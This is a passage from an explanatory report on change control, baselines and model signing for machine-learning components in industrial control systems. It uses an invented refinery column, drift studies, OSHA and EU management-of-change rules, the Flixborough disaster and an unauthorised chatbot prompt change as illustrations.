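# Change control and access restriction for machine-learning components in industrial control systems

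## Plant control systems and the parts of a learned component that can be altered

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs a physical process, such as a refinery, a power station or a water works. Many of these systems now include learned components, which are models trained on data, together with the thresholds, prompts and data preparation around them. Anyone who can alter one of those pieces can alter how the plant behaves. Industry has long used two defences against bad alterations. Change control requires people to review, authorise and record a change before they make it. Access restriction uses locks, passwords and network barriers to limit who or what can make changes. Both were developed for equipment that engineers can inspect and program logic that they can read, but a trained model is mostly numbers that no one can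 read in that way.

### The control loop and the equipment around it

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature in a vessel, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value the operators want, and sends a correction to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The cycle then repeats. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the usual cycle time between milliseconds and minutes. Operational technology includes industrial control systems as well as building automation and door locks. Loops are often nested, with one loop supplying the set point of another, so an error in the first loop affects the second and the actuators it controls.

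Several kinds of equipment run these loops. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that controls one machine or one part of a process by following an engineer's instructions stored in its memory. A distributed control system links many such controllers on one site to a supervisory controller, which sends them set points and collects their data. For pipelines, power grids and water networks, which spread over long distances, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system does similar work from a control centre. Operators monitor these systems on screens, where they can also change set points and controller settings. A database called the historian stores the readings, so it is the natural source of training data.

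Hazardous processes often have a safety instrumented system in addition to the ordinary controls. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, which gives operators more information but weakens the separation.

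### Where machine learning sits

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, from field devices at level 0 up to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses those levels to map applications of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this joint guidance on 3 December 2025 with its co-authors, the FBI, the US National Security Agency's AI centre and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

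| Purdue level | Equipment | Uses of AI in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Programmable and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Distributed control systems, SCADA, operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
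| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including the historian | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that help with workflow; analysis of plant data alongside office data |

Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Language models are less separated from the process than the table suggests, though. A language model on the business network is not connected to any valve, but it can draft a work order that sends a technician to adjust one.

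The guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, and contains no rule on who may alter or retrain a model. In the passages that come closest, CISA and its co-authors tell owners to control who can view or modify plant data, to give everyone who develops, deploys or maintains an AI system a clear role, and to apply ordinary access controls to AI systems. They also recommend passing a model's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process, but this covers changes the model proposes to the plant, not changes to the model itself. They advise owners to keep refining models with new plant data but do not say who should approve the refined version. Some vendors now build AI into their devices, and the guidance is that owners should ask where a vendor hosts its models and keep the ability to switch AI features off. Its list of contract terms does not include notice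 before the vendor alters a model.

Further American guidance was at an early stage in April 2026, when NIST issued *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note inviting operators to help write a set of risk management practices.

### Training, parameters and drift

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The simplest model for estimating a product's purity would multiply each temperature, pressure and flow by its own weight and add up the results. A neural network chains many such sums together and may contain thousands of weights, or billions. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026), a plan for the controls of a US particle physics laboratory, describes training as adjusting the weights until the model's predictions match the training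 data well enough. An engineer who reads the controller instruction "if pressure exceeds 12 bar, open the vent" can predict the effect of changing 12 to 14, but not the effect of changing one weight among thousands.

Plants use such models largely because instruments often cannot track important quantities such as quality, concentration or yield continuously. A model known as a soft sensor estimates them from quantities that instruments can track. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* that these estimates diverge from the real process as sensors age, raw material varies and maintenance crews replace parts. This growing mismatch is called drift. Correcting it with fresh sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, during which the biased estimates can affect control, alarms and production schedules.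 Drift has two forms, which often occur together. In data drift, the inputs move into ranges that were rare in the training data. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and output changes, so the same readings imply a different output.

In *From Drift to Adaptation to the Failed ML Model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) used recorded data from a 660 MW thermal power plant. They trained two small neural networks on January data to predict the pressure drop of flue gas across an air preheater from six temperatures and two oxygen readings. On held-out January data, the models accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation. The researchers then ran the models on later data as if in service, and counted a model as failed once its daily error exceeded twice its original test value three times in a row. Both models failed between 7 and 10 April. By then, the distribution of the inputs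 and the correlations between them had shifted. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent data, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, where a model fitted to April data may no longer predict January data well.

Researchers disagree about how freely a plant should retrain its models. Zong and colleagues write that industrial models are frozen after validation because changing the parameters invalidates the certification and may break behaviour that worked. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), on detecting anomalies in industrial control systems, advocates frequent recalibration and retraining because the data shifts over time even in the standard test datasets, making a fixed model outdated. Freezing is not universal in industry, since *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) reports that automatic retraining has run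 in working factories since 2023. Both approaches carry real risks, and a plant that freezes its model is still exposed to drift.

### An invented example: the distillation column

The following plant is invented. A distillation column at a refinery separates butane from heavier liquids. Butane boils off at the top, and the heavier product leaves at the bottom, where any remaining butane is an impurity. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) describes a real column of this type, where temperature, pressure and flow readings are the inputs to an online estimate of the butane left in the bottom product.

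The invented column has four pieces of software that matter here:

- An estimator, at level 2, calculates the butane impurity every minute. The distributed control system uses the estimate to adjust the heat supply. It accepts only values between 0 and 3 per cent. Outside that range a fallback controller takes over, a conventional loop that holds one temperature in the column steady.
- A fault detector, also at level 2, gives the column's behaviour a score between 0 and 1 every minute and raises an alarm at 0.80.
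- A language-model assistant, at level 4, reads alarms and maintenance notes and drafts work orders, which a supervisor signs.
- A retraining job, at level 3, runs once a month. It takes recent readings from the historian and recent laboratory results, and produces new parameters for both the estimator and the fault detector.

A separate safety instrumented system, which contains no learned component, cuts the heat if the pressure gets too high. It protects against a burst vessel but would not prevent a month of impure product.

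### What can be altered

A deployed model comes with a lot of other software. In the framework that Miceli and colleagues plan for Fermilab, each model package contains the model, a script that fetches and reformats live data, scripts that deliver the output to its destination, scripts that monitor performance, and a record of the software each of these needs. The framework also stores versions of the training data. The column's eight kinds of alterable part also include thresholds, output limits and prompts.

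| Part | What an alteration does at the column |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Shifts the impurity estimates, perhaps everywhere, perhaps only at high load or with one type of feed |
| Threshold | At 0.90 instead of 0.80, faults that score 0.85 no longer raise an alarm |
| Prompt | One added sentence, such as "treat repeated alarms as low priority", changes which repairs come first |
| Output limits | With a range of 0 to 6 per cent, a wild estimate can steer the heat supply before the fallback controller takes over |
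| Training data | If someone deletes the winter months, the next version is fitted to a plant that has no winter |
| Data preparation | A new unit, filter or averaging interval feeds different inputs to the same parameters |
| Software libraries | An update may treat missing readings or rounding differently, so the same model file gives different outputs |
| Retraining job | A new schedule, data window or acceptance test affects every later version of both models |

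Changing one part can also change the effect of another. Suppose the monthly job replaces the fault detector's parameters but the alarm threshold stays at 0.80. The new version may give a score of 0.74 to a fault that the old one scored at 0.83. That fault would no longer trigger the alarm, even though a comparison of settings before and after the update would show no difference.

The retraining job deserves more scrutiny than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. When their two models failed, Ashraf and colleagues updated each in three ways: adjusting every layer of the network, adjusting only the last layer, and combining several models in an ensemble. Adjusting every layer gave the largest error of the three (0.0674) with data in five-day batches, but the smallest (0.0384) with eight-day batches. (In the text, they prefer the ensemble for five-day batches, although the errors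 they list are lower for the last-layer update.) These results cover one piece of equipment over a few weeks, which is too little to recommend a method. They do show that batch length can determine whether an update is good or poor, even though it looks like a routine setting.

The timing of retraining also depends on settings. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common arrangements, retraining on a daily or weekly schedule and retraining when a monitored error stays above a limit for a set number of consecutive periods. Someone who raises that limit postpones the next version of the model without accessing the model itself.

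Under the Fermilab plan, changing the tag on a new version's package to "deployed" should automatically unpack and activate everything in it, at least for models that run on central servers. This is convenient, but it means that anyone allowed to edit the tag can change the control system.

A learned component's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay the same. Zong and colleagues added a layer outside a frozen soft sensor. The layer uses a language model to infer probable plant changes from shift logs and maintenance records, then applies a bounded correction to the sensor's output. In tests on a mineral thickening process and a standard simulated penicillin fermentation, this cut the average error by more than 20 per cent under major shifts. The design is attractive because it leaves the validated model intact, but the number operators see also depends on a language model and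 on how a technician worded a log entry. Protecting only the parameter file would therefore leave other ways to change that number.

### Change control and access restriction

Change control determines which changes people make. In the process industries, this is called management of change, a review that comes before any modification except a replacement in kind (one that meets the original design specification). Access restriction determines who or what can make a change, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. An example is the key switch on a programmable controller, which Stouffer and colleagues recommend leaving in the "Run" position except during active programming. The two are separate controls, although a well-run plant has both, and each fails in its own way without the other.

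In a case from outside industry, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in May 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which says that someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. and circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised new checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt. If xAI's account is right, it had a review process, but nothing in the system blocked a change that had not been reviewed.

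Outsiders can cause the same failure, because a change procedure does not stop people who never submit a request. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* warned of intrusions into controls exposed to the internet. The Record's *Hacktivists tampered with Canadian industrial systems, cyber agency warns* reports that intruders changed the water pressure at a utility, set off false alarms by tampering with a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, and altered the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, which became dangerous before workers stepped in.

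A learned component can also fail without an intruder. The January and April power plant data that Ashraf and colleagues used also differed in averaging interval, with each January record covering 10 minutes of readings and each April record covering 8. The researchers chose this deliberately, to imitate a plant that changes its sampling rate to suit storage and maintenance costs. They name the new interval as one possible reason for the models' failure, alongside drift in the process, but their experiment cannot separate the two. At the distillation column, a data engineer with a valid password could make a similar change to save disk space and pass every access check. Reviewers would connect the storage setting to the heat supply only if they checked which models read those records.

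The column's retraining job is in the same position as that engineer. It needs permission to replace the parameters, and it uses that permission every month. Tighter passwords would keep other people and programs away from the parameters, but the job's own changes would still go unreviewed.

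## What counts as a change

The invented refinery has to review the retraining job's new parameters only if it counts them as a change. Plants take their definitions of a change from process safety, where the typical example is a new pipe or a different catalyst, and from computer security. Process-safety rules exempt some alterations from review, and on paper a monthly retraining job fits the main exemption fairly well.

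### The American process-safety rule

The main American rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. It applies to processes that involve a listed chemical above a set quantity (1,500 pounds for chlorine, for instance) or at least 10,000 pounds, about 4.5 tonnes, of flammable gas or liquid in one location. It exempts retail sites, oil and gas drilling, remote sites with no permanent staff, and some stored fuels. The rule would normally cover a refinery column that separates butane, but probably not a factory that uses a neural network to inspect car parts, in which case it would not require the factory to review anything.

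Paragraph (l) deals with management of change. The employer must have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. Those procedures must address five matters before any change. Each is listed here with what it might mean for new estimator parameters at the column:

- The technical basis for the change: laboratory results have disagreed with the estimates since the refinery switched to a different crude oil.
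- The impact on safety and health: an estimate that is too high makes the control system add heat, which raises the pressure.
- Modifications to operating procedures: operators may need a new instruction on when to switch to the fallback controller.
- The time period for the change: the new version might run as a two-week trial.
- Authorisation requirements: someone has to decide who signs.

As the column is set up, the job runs every month without anyone recording an answer to any of these.

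The employer must also inform and train the operators, and any maintenance or contract workers whose tasks the change affects, before the affected part of the process starts up. This timing suits a plant that stops for a modification, but a new model version can take over while the column is running, so the sensible equivalent is to do this before the new version goes live. If the change alters the operating procedures or the process safety information (the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment), the employer must update those too. A modification significant enough to alter the process safety information also requires a safety review before start-up.

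OSHA has long expected that record to cover software. In a letter to an engineering firm, OSHA (1992) wrote that it anticipated loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control and interlock systems. These documents work well for detecting changes to a conventional program, because new logic usually means a new flow chart. But a narrative description of the column's estimator as calculating butane from certain temperatures, pressures and flows would still be accurate after retraining, so it would not reveal the change.

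The rule exempts replacements in kind, each defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the worn one. *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, a SAFTENG post for safety practitioners, points out that the rule does not define "change". It says engineers have for years accepted a valve as a replacement in kind if its materials and its pressure and temperature ratings match the old one's, but it disputes that practice. A non-binding appendix to the rule defines a change as any modification to equipment, procedures, raw materials or processing conditions other than a replacement in kind. Its examples include "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks".

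Something that counts as a change may still need only a short review. The appendix suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

### Flixborough

Much of the caution about modifications goes back to 1 June 1974, when an explosion at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a chain of six reactors. In March, staff had found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. Managers met and decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe. The Court of Inquiry into the disaster found that nobody at the meeting saw this as anything other than "a routine plumbing job".

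Staff calculated that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that it could withstand the pressure if it were straight. But the reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe had two bends, and it hung between flexible bellows that took a thrust of about 38 tonnes. Nobody calculated whether the bellows could bear it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Before start-up, staff tested the assembly for leaks, at a pressure below the setting of the safety valves. The Court concluded that the strength test in the British Standard would almost certainly have broken the assembly, and so prevented the disaster. The bypass went into service without that test and failed two months later.

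The Court also rejected a rival theory that a smaller pipe nearby failed first. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator HSE, still mentions a fire on that pipe as a possible cause. The Court's main recommendation was that plants should design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

An earlier alteration may be more instructive for machine-learning components. Mundy recounts in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that staff had dealt with a previous small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which cracked the steel. Spraying water on a vessel does not look like a plant modification, and Mundy doubts that even a formal review would have found the danger unless it included both a chemist and an engineer who knew about corrosion.

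### Other definitions of a change

European inspectors work with a stricter exemption. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a set of inspection criteria for sites under the EU's law on major accident hazards, defines a change as anything, permanent or temporary, "which may have some influence on safety conditions". It exempts the substitution of the same elements but lists a part that is not identical to the original as a typical change. New parameters are not identical to the old ones. The criteria, which are guidance rather than a technical standard, also list changes to supporting IT programmes and control-room configurations.

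They contain a second exemption, for instrument and control-system changes within pre-defined parameters, and give the example of a temperature that may fluctuate within a certain range. Retraining is different because it alters the control logic itself, though a plant might try to claim the exemption for it. Setting limits beforehand is still useful, and some regulators have built the idea into rules for approving changes in advance.

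The main standard for safety instrumented systems is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission sells. The free official preview, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), lists a clause on modifying these systems and a subclause on configuration management in its table of contents, but ends before their text. A textbook, *Safety Instrumented Systems*, quotes the 2004 American version of the standard, which requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve changes to the safety system other than replacement in kind ("like for like"). According to the preview of a companion report, IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), one reason for the later revision is that plants increasingly share automation systems across several safety functions. In such a plant, one modification can weaken more than one protection.

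OSHA (2000) accepted an earlier American standard for safety instrumented systems as good engineering practice under its own rule, though not as the only acceptable practice. None of this applies directly to the column's models, because they are part of the ordinary controls rather than a safety instrumented system.

The US alarm standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, both treat management of change as a stage in the life of an alarm. Under them, a plant reviews and authorises a new alarm setting before anyone enters it.

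In computer security, by contrast, NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires each organisation to determine and document which types of change it will control. Under control CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, the organisation must then review proposed changes of those types, approve or reject them with their effects on security and privacy in mind, and keep records. For systems with a moderate or high potential impact, it must also test changes before finalising them. A note for industrial systems recommends aligning this process with the plant's management of change.

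This flexibility is reasonable because the catalogue has to suit both office networks and pipelines. But a plant could list changes to firmware, network settings and controller logic as controlled, leave out changes to model parameters, and arguably still meet the wording of CM-3.

### Is retraining a replacement in kind?

A refinery that wanted to skip review of its monthly retraining could argue as follows:

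1. A replacement that satisfies the design specification needs no management-of-change review.
2. A retrained model with the same inputs, the same outputs and the same accuracy target satisfies the design specification.
3. So retraining needs no management-of-change review.

The first premise follows from the American rule. An opponent could object that new parameters are a program revision, not a replacement, but the refinery could answer that the program is the same and only its numbers are new. The second premise needs more scrutiny.

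Suppose the column's specification requires an average error of no more than 0.10 percentage points of butane. The current estimator is off by 0.08 points at every load. The retrained one is off by 0.05 points at normal load, which accounts for 90 per cent of the test records, and by 0.25 points at high load, which accounts for the rest. Its average error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.07 points, so it meets the specification and beats the current estimator. But at high load, its error is about three times the current estimator's. If it underestimates butane then, the control system supplies too little heat and the refinery sells impure product during its busiest periods. The output limits of 0 to 3 per cent would not catch an error that small.

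The refinery relied on the old version's even performance but never recorded it as a requirement. That performance came from the training data, which happened to include enough hours at high load. In this sense, part of a learned component's specification is implicit in the feeds, seasons and loads its training data covers, and in their proportions. Retraining on a different month's records changes that part of the specification. The Flixborough bypass is a close parallel because it met the two requirements that anyone had checked but failed on a third that nobody had stated.

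A stricter specification would help the refinery. It could set a maximum error for each load, feed type and season, and require that known faults still score above the alarm threshold. A defender of the argument can reply that the original specification was just badly written, and that these additions would make the exemption safe to use. But engineers often use a trained model because they cannot write down the relation they need, so even if a longer specification covers more of what they rely on, there is no obvious point at which it covers everything.

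Valves have unstated properties too, as SAFTENG's complaint about the usual test suggests. But a manufacturer makes two valves of one model from the same drawing, so they tend to share even their unstated properties. Each monthly version of the estimator comes from different data, so it is less likely than a replacement valve to share the unstated properties of its predecessor.

Some model replacements deserve the exemption. If a server fails and a technician copies the approved parameter file, unaltered, to an identical machine with identical software, the model should behave the same. Retraining on the same data is a less clear case because the data don't fully specify the model. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on the same records can produce different parameters and, for borderline inputs, different behaviour. When a model is retrained on new data, the safer default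 is to treat the result as a change and then decide how much review it needs.

### Five cases at the column

*The alarm threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.90.* This is a change under practically every definition above. The appendix to the American rule names changes in alarms, and the alarm standards exist partly to control them. It is still a change if a shift supervisor does it for one weekend to silence a nuisance alarm. The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors a time limit. Operators also lose an alarm when retraining pushes a fault's score below an unchanged threshold. A plant that reviews only threshold changes would miss this, so it would do better to define an alarm change as any change in which faults raise an alarm.

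Suppose someone adds the sentence "treat repeated alarms as low priority" to the prompt of the refinery's assistant. Giving a human maintenance planner the same written instruction would change a maintenance procedure, which the European criteria list as a typical change. The prompt is also a procedure, so the new sentence needs review, probably a short one. The supervisor's signature on every work order doesn't replace that review, because the supervisor sees only the orders that the assistant drafts, as it ranks them, and may never learn about a repair that it ranked too low to draft. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt presumably doesn't need review, but a plant should run a few standard cases through the assistant before relying on that.

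*The same parameters run on a new software library.* This is a program revision, and often an urgent one, because library updates fix security flaws. It is also the refinery's strongest case for claiming the exemption for replacement in kind. Engineers can feed a year of recorded readings to the old and new installations and compare the outputs minute by minute. Since the parameters are the same, any difference comes from the software. If the outputs differ only by rounding, the refinery has about the most direct evidence it could get for the exemption, though only for conditions that occurred that year. Someone still has to know about the update and run the comparison before the refinery claims the exemption.

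*A technician recalibrates a temperature sensor.* This is ordinary maintenance that restores the sensor to its specification, but it can be a substantial change for the estimator. If the sensor read 2 °C too high throughout the training period, the estimator's parameters in effect compensate for the error. After recalibration the reading drops by 2 °C, although the column is no cooler. A cooler column bottom normally means more butane left in the product. If the estimator adds 0.1 percentage points for each degree the reading falls, its butane estimate rises by 0.2 points and the control system adds heat that the column does not need.

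Correcting one fault has exposed another that had been cancelling it out. Holding a review for every recalibration would be excessive, but a plant could keep a list of which models read which sensors and check those models after the sensor is recalibrated. Similarly, the use of cooling water at Flixborough was a maintenance task that affected a part nobody was thinking about.

*The plant drifts and nobody changes the model.* Management of change does little about drift, because it applies before a change is made and no one proposes drift such as the slow fouling of a heat exchanger. Some drift does follow from a deliberate decision. A switch to a new raw material, for example, is a change in process technology under the American appendix, and reviewers of that switch could be required to consider the models it affects.

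The American rule requires employers to update their process hazard analysis, the systematic study of what could go wrong, at least every five years so that it matches the current process. That is far too slow for a learned component. The power-plant models that Ashraf and colleagues trained on January data failed in early April. Drift is better treated as a reason to reopen an old approval than as a change in itself. The plant sets a limit on the model's error, and a review starts when the error exceeds it.

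### Existing procedures or new triggers

The argument for leaving the rules as they are is that they are already broad. The American rule covers technology, equipment and procedures without naming particular devices. OSHA describes it as performance-oriented, meaning it sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them. The rule's appendix names program revisions, and the European criteria name IT programmes. NIST also advises plants to align security changes with process-safety changes.

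On this view, the difficulty is recognising changes, which is an old problem. The Joint Research Centre's list of common failures begins with screening failures, in which staff do not see that a proposed change raises the risk. Existing practice can also handle some of the difficulties that models pose. Mundy describes plants that approve urgent changes through a streamlined process and assess them fully at the first opportunity, which would suit a model that fails outside working hours. A separate procedure for AI could make matters worse by slowing approval, since Mundy also warns that people may try to bypass a process that is too slow.

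The opposing argument is that these procedures start only when someone proposes a change. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* describes a conventional software change as discrete, dated and attributable to a specific decision, and argues that retraining breaks this pattern. It adds that a laboratory remains responsible for revalidating a system even when the vendor controls the timing and content of updates. *Effective Change Management to Mitigate AI Risks*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, discusses models that update themselves continuously and may behave differently without clear documentation. These arguments come from laboratories and corporate IT rather than from accidents in process plants, but the column's retraining job fits both descriptions.

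The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The five cases suggest that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover the threshold, the prompt, the library and the retraining job, but nothing starts the procedure when no one has proposed a change. Useful triggers would include a completed retraining run, notice of a vendor's update, work on a sensor that supplies data to a model, and an error above a set limit. A plant can add these triggers to its own procedures without waiting for a new law.

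A plant can add the triggers, but nothing requires it to. If it leaves them out, an inspector would have to argue from general wording that the omission was a violation. The workload also matters, because two models retrained monthly mean 24 reviews a year, which is manageable with checklists but unworkable with full hazard studies.

### NIST's unfinished project

NIST has begun to adapt its SP 800-53 security controls to AI through a planned series of overlays, each of which selects controls and adds guidance for a particular kind of system. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). In one of the outline's two use cases, which is similar to the column, a model analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures, automates work orders, and receives updates based on the maintenance that was needed.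 NIST planned five reports, with drafts of the first two due by June 2026 and final versions of all five in 2027 if resources allow. As of 20 October 2026, the project page listed nothing later than the January outline.

The page listed a new name for the project, which began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's earlier documents keep their old titles, so both names are in use.

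The January outline has draft wording on baselines, least privilege and impact analysis. It also has one trigger of the kind models seem to need, a recommendation to scan for vulnerabilities "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", but it does not define "significant". The outline lists CM-3 only among further controls that NIST proposes to include, and has no text yet on which model changes an organisation should control.

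## Identifying, recording and restoring the approved version

When reviewers approve new parameters for the column's estimator, they approve a specific set of files and settings, which engineers call the approved version, or baseline. Inspectors later compare the running system with this baseline, and operators restore it when an update goes wrong. On a programmable controller, the baseline is mostly a program that an engineer can print and file, but a learned component needs a longer record.

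### What the record contains

Control CM-2 in NIST's security catalogue requires an organisation to document a baseline configuration for each system and keep it current. In its January outline for predictive models, NIST drafted extra guidance for this control because baselines for office computers may omit machine-learning libraries, model architectures and the computing environment. Organisations are to treat "AI components and dynamic models" as part of the baseline, including infrastructure, software, data and pipeline configurations, and "model configuration artifacts". The last phrase presumably covers model parameters, but the paragraph does not mention them, nor does it mention thresholds, prompts or test results. NIST put the new text in the control's discussion, so the requirement itself is unchanged.

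A usable record of one approved version at the refinery might look like this:

| Item | What the refinery keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The file itself | A second training run on the same data may give different numbers |
| Thresholds and output limits | Alarm at 0.80; estimates accepted from 0 to 3 per cent | These settings often sit in the control system, away from the model's files |
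| Prompt | The assistant's full instructions | Staff may edit the text without changing its name or version number |
| Data snapshot | A copy of the training readings and laboratory results | The historian may later average or delete old readings |
| Preparation code | Scripts that filter, average and convert the readings | The parameters suit only the inputs that these scripts produce |
| Libraries | Exact version numbers, with the operating system and processor type | An instruction to install the latest version gives a different result next month |
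| Test results | The error at each load and with each feed, plus the test records | An average can hide a weak range |
| Plant conditions | Tray type, sensor calibrations, crude oils in use | The test results apply to the plant as it was at the time |

A plant can usually rebuild ordinary software from archived source code, but for a machine-learning component it has to archive the trained model as well as the training script and data. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a model of this size, since two hundred sensors that report once a minute for three months produce about 26 million values, or roughly 200 megabytes.

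CISA and its co-authors also advise owners to inventory their AI components and anything that relies on them. The loop that adjusts the heat supply relies on the estimator, so the inventory would include it.

### Hashes and signatures

Engineers use a cryptographic hash to check whether a server holds the approved files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of one weight gives an entirely different one. There are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values, so two different files will practically never share a hash by accident. Cryptographers also designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly build a matching file on purpose.

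An intruder who can replace the parameter file may also be able to replace the list of hashes, but a digital signature on the list makes the change detectable. The approver holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the list to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the list since.

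Suppose the refinery has begun to review each retrained version. The procedure would run as follows:

1. After the review, a program calculates the hash of every file in the approved version.
2. The program writes each file's location and hash into a list called a manifest.
3. The approver signs the manifest with the private key.
4. Before loading the model, the server checks the signature against the approver's public key. A failure means that someone has altered the manifest or that a different key signed it.
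5. The server recalculates the hashes of its own files and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, it refuses to load the model and alerts the staff.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the hashing and the manifest. The documentation for the signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* gives the same order for the checks, with the signature checked before the file hashes.

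The idea of signing the whole manifest once comes from a model-signing format described by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025). The signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (which split text into units for a language model). NVIDIA signs model versions in this format. If the refinery signed each file separately, someone could combine the June parameters with the August preparation script, and every file would pass verification although nobody had tested the pair. With one signature over the manifest, that combination fails.

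Checking a model's signature has to include checking who signed it. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the signing tool, gives a verification command that includes the expected signer's identity. If the column's retraining job signed its own output, the signature would show only that the job had produced the files.

The check covers only what is in the manifest. If the alarm threshold is stored in the distributed control system, an engineer can raise it from 0.80 to 0.90 and every hash will still match. The check also reads the files on disk, but the server produces estimates from a copy of the model in memory, which may have been loaded before someone restored the correct file. Restarting the model straight after the check mostly fixes this. Sharif's individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force goes further, proposing to tie signing keys to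 a particular running model and sign each output. The draft is not an internet standard.

### Bills of materials for bought-in models

A refinery that buys a model depends on the vendor for much of this record. A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of such a list for AI systems. They fall into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, they include a version, the time of the latest update, a hash of the weights or model file, and the model the producer derived it from. If the producer gives no version number, whoever writes the bill should record it as unknown.

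If a vendor issues a new bill of materials with each delivery, the refinery can detect a model that was changed without notice, because its hash will differ even when the version number is the same. The refinery can also recalculate the hash itself if it has the model files. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the refinery has to rely on the hash the vendor reports.

The elements are voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that they could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. They add to the general elements for all software, which the agencies updated on 29 July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Even with both lists, the refinery still has to record its own thresholds, output limits and prompts, since the vendor may not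 know them.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the files are the ones someone approved, but not that they should have been approved. A retrained estimator that performs badly at high load would still pass the check every day once a supervisor had approved it.

A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed. Altering one weight in the tenth decimal place and retraining the whole model both produce an unrelated hash, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. Some mismatches are harmless, such as when a program saves the same parameters with a new date inside the file.

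Identical files can also behave differently. Another type of processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the record includes the processor. Even on one machine, language models often respond differently to the same input because, as CISA and its co-authors note, engineers usually build in randomness. The refinery's assistant might therefore rank the same repair differently from one day to the next, even if every hash matches.

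The plant can also change while the files stay the same, for example when a technician recalibrates a sensor that the estimator reads. No check on the files can detect the resulting error, so the refinery would have to compare the estimates with laboratory results.

### Baselines on the electricity grid

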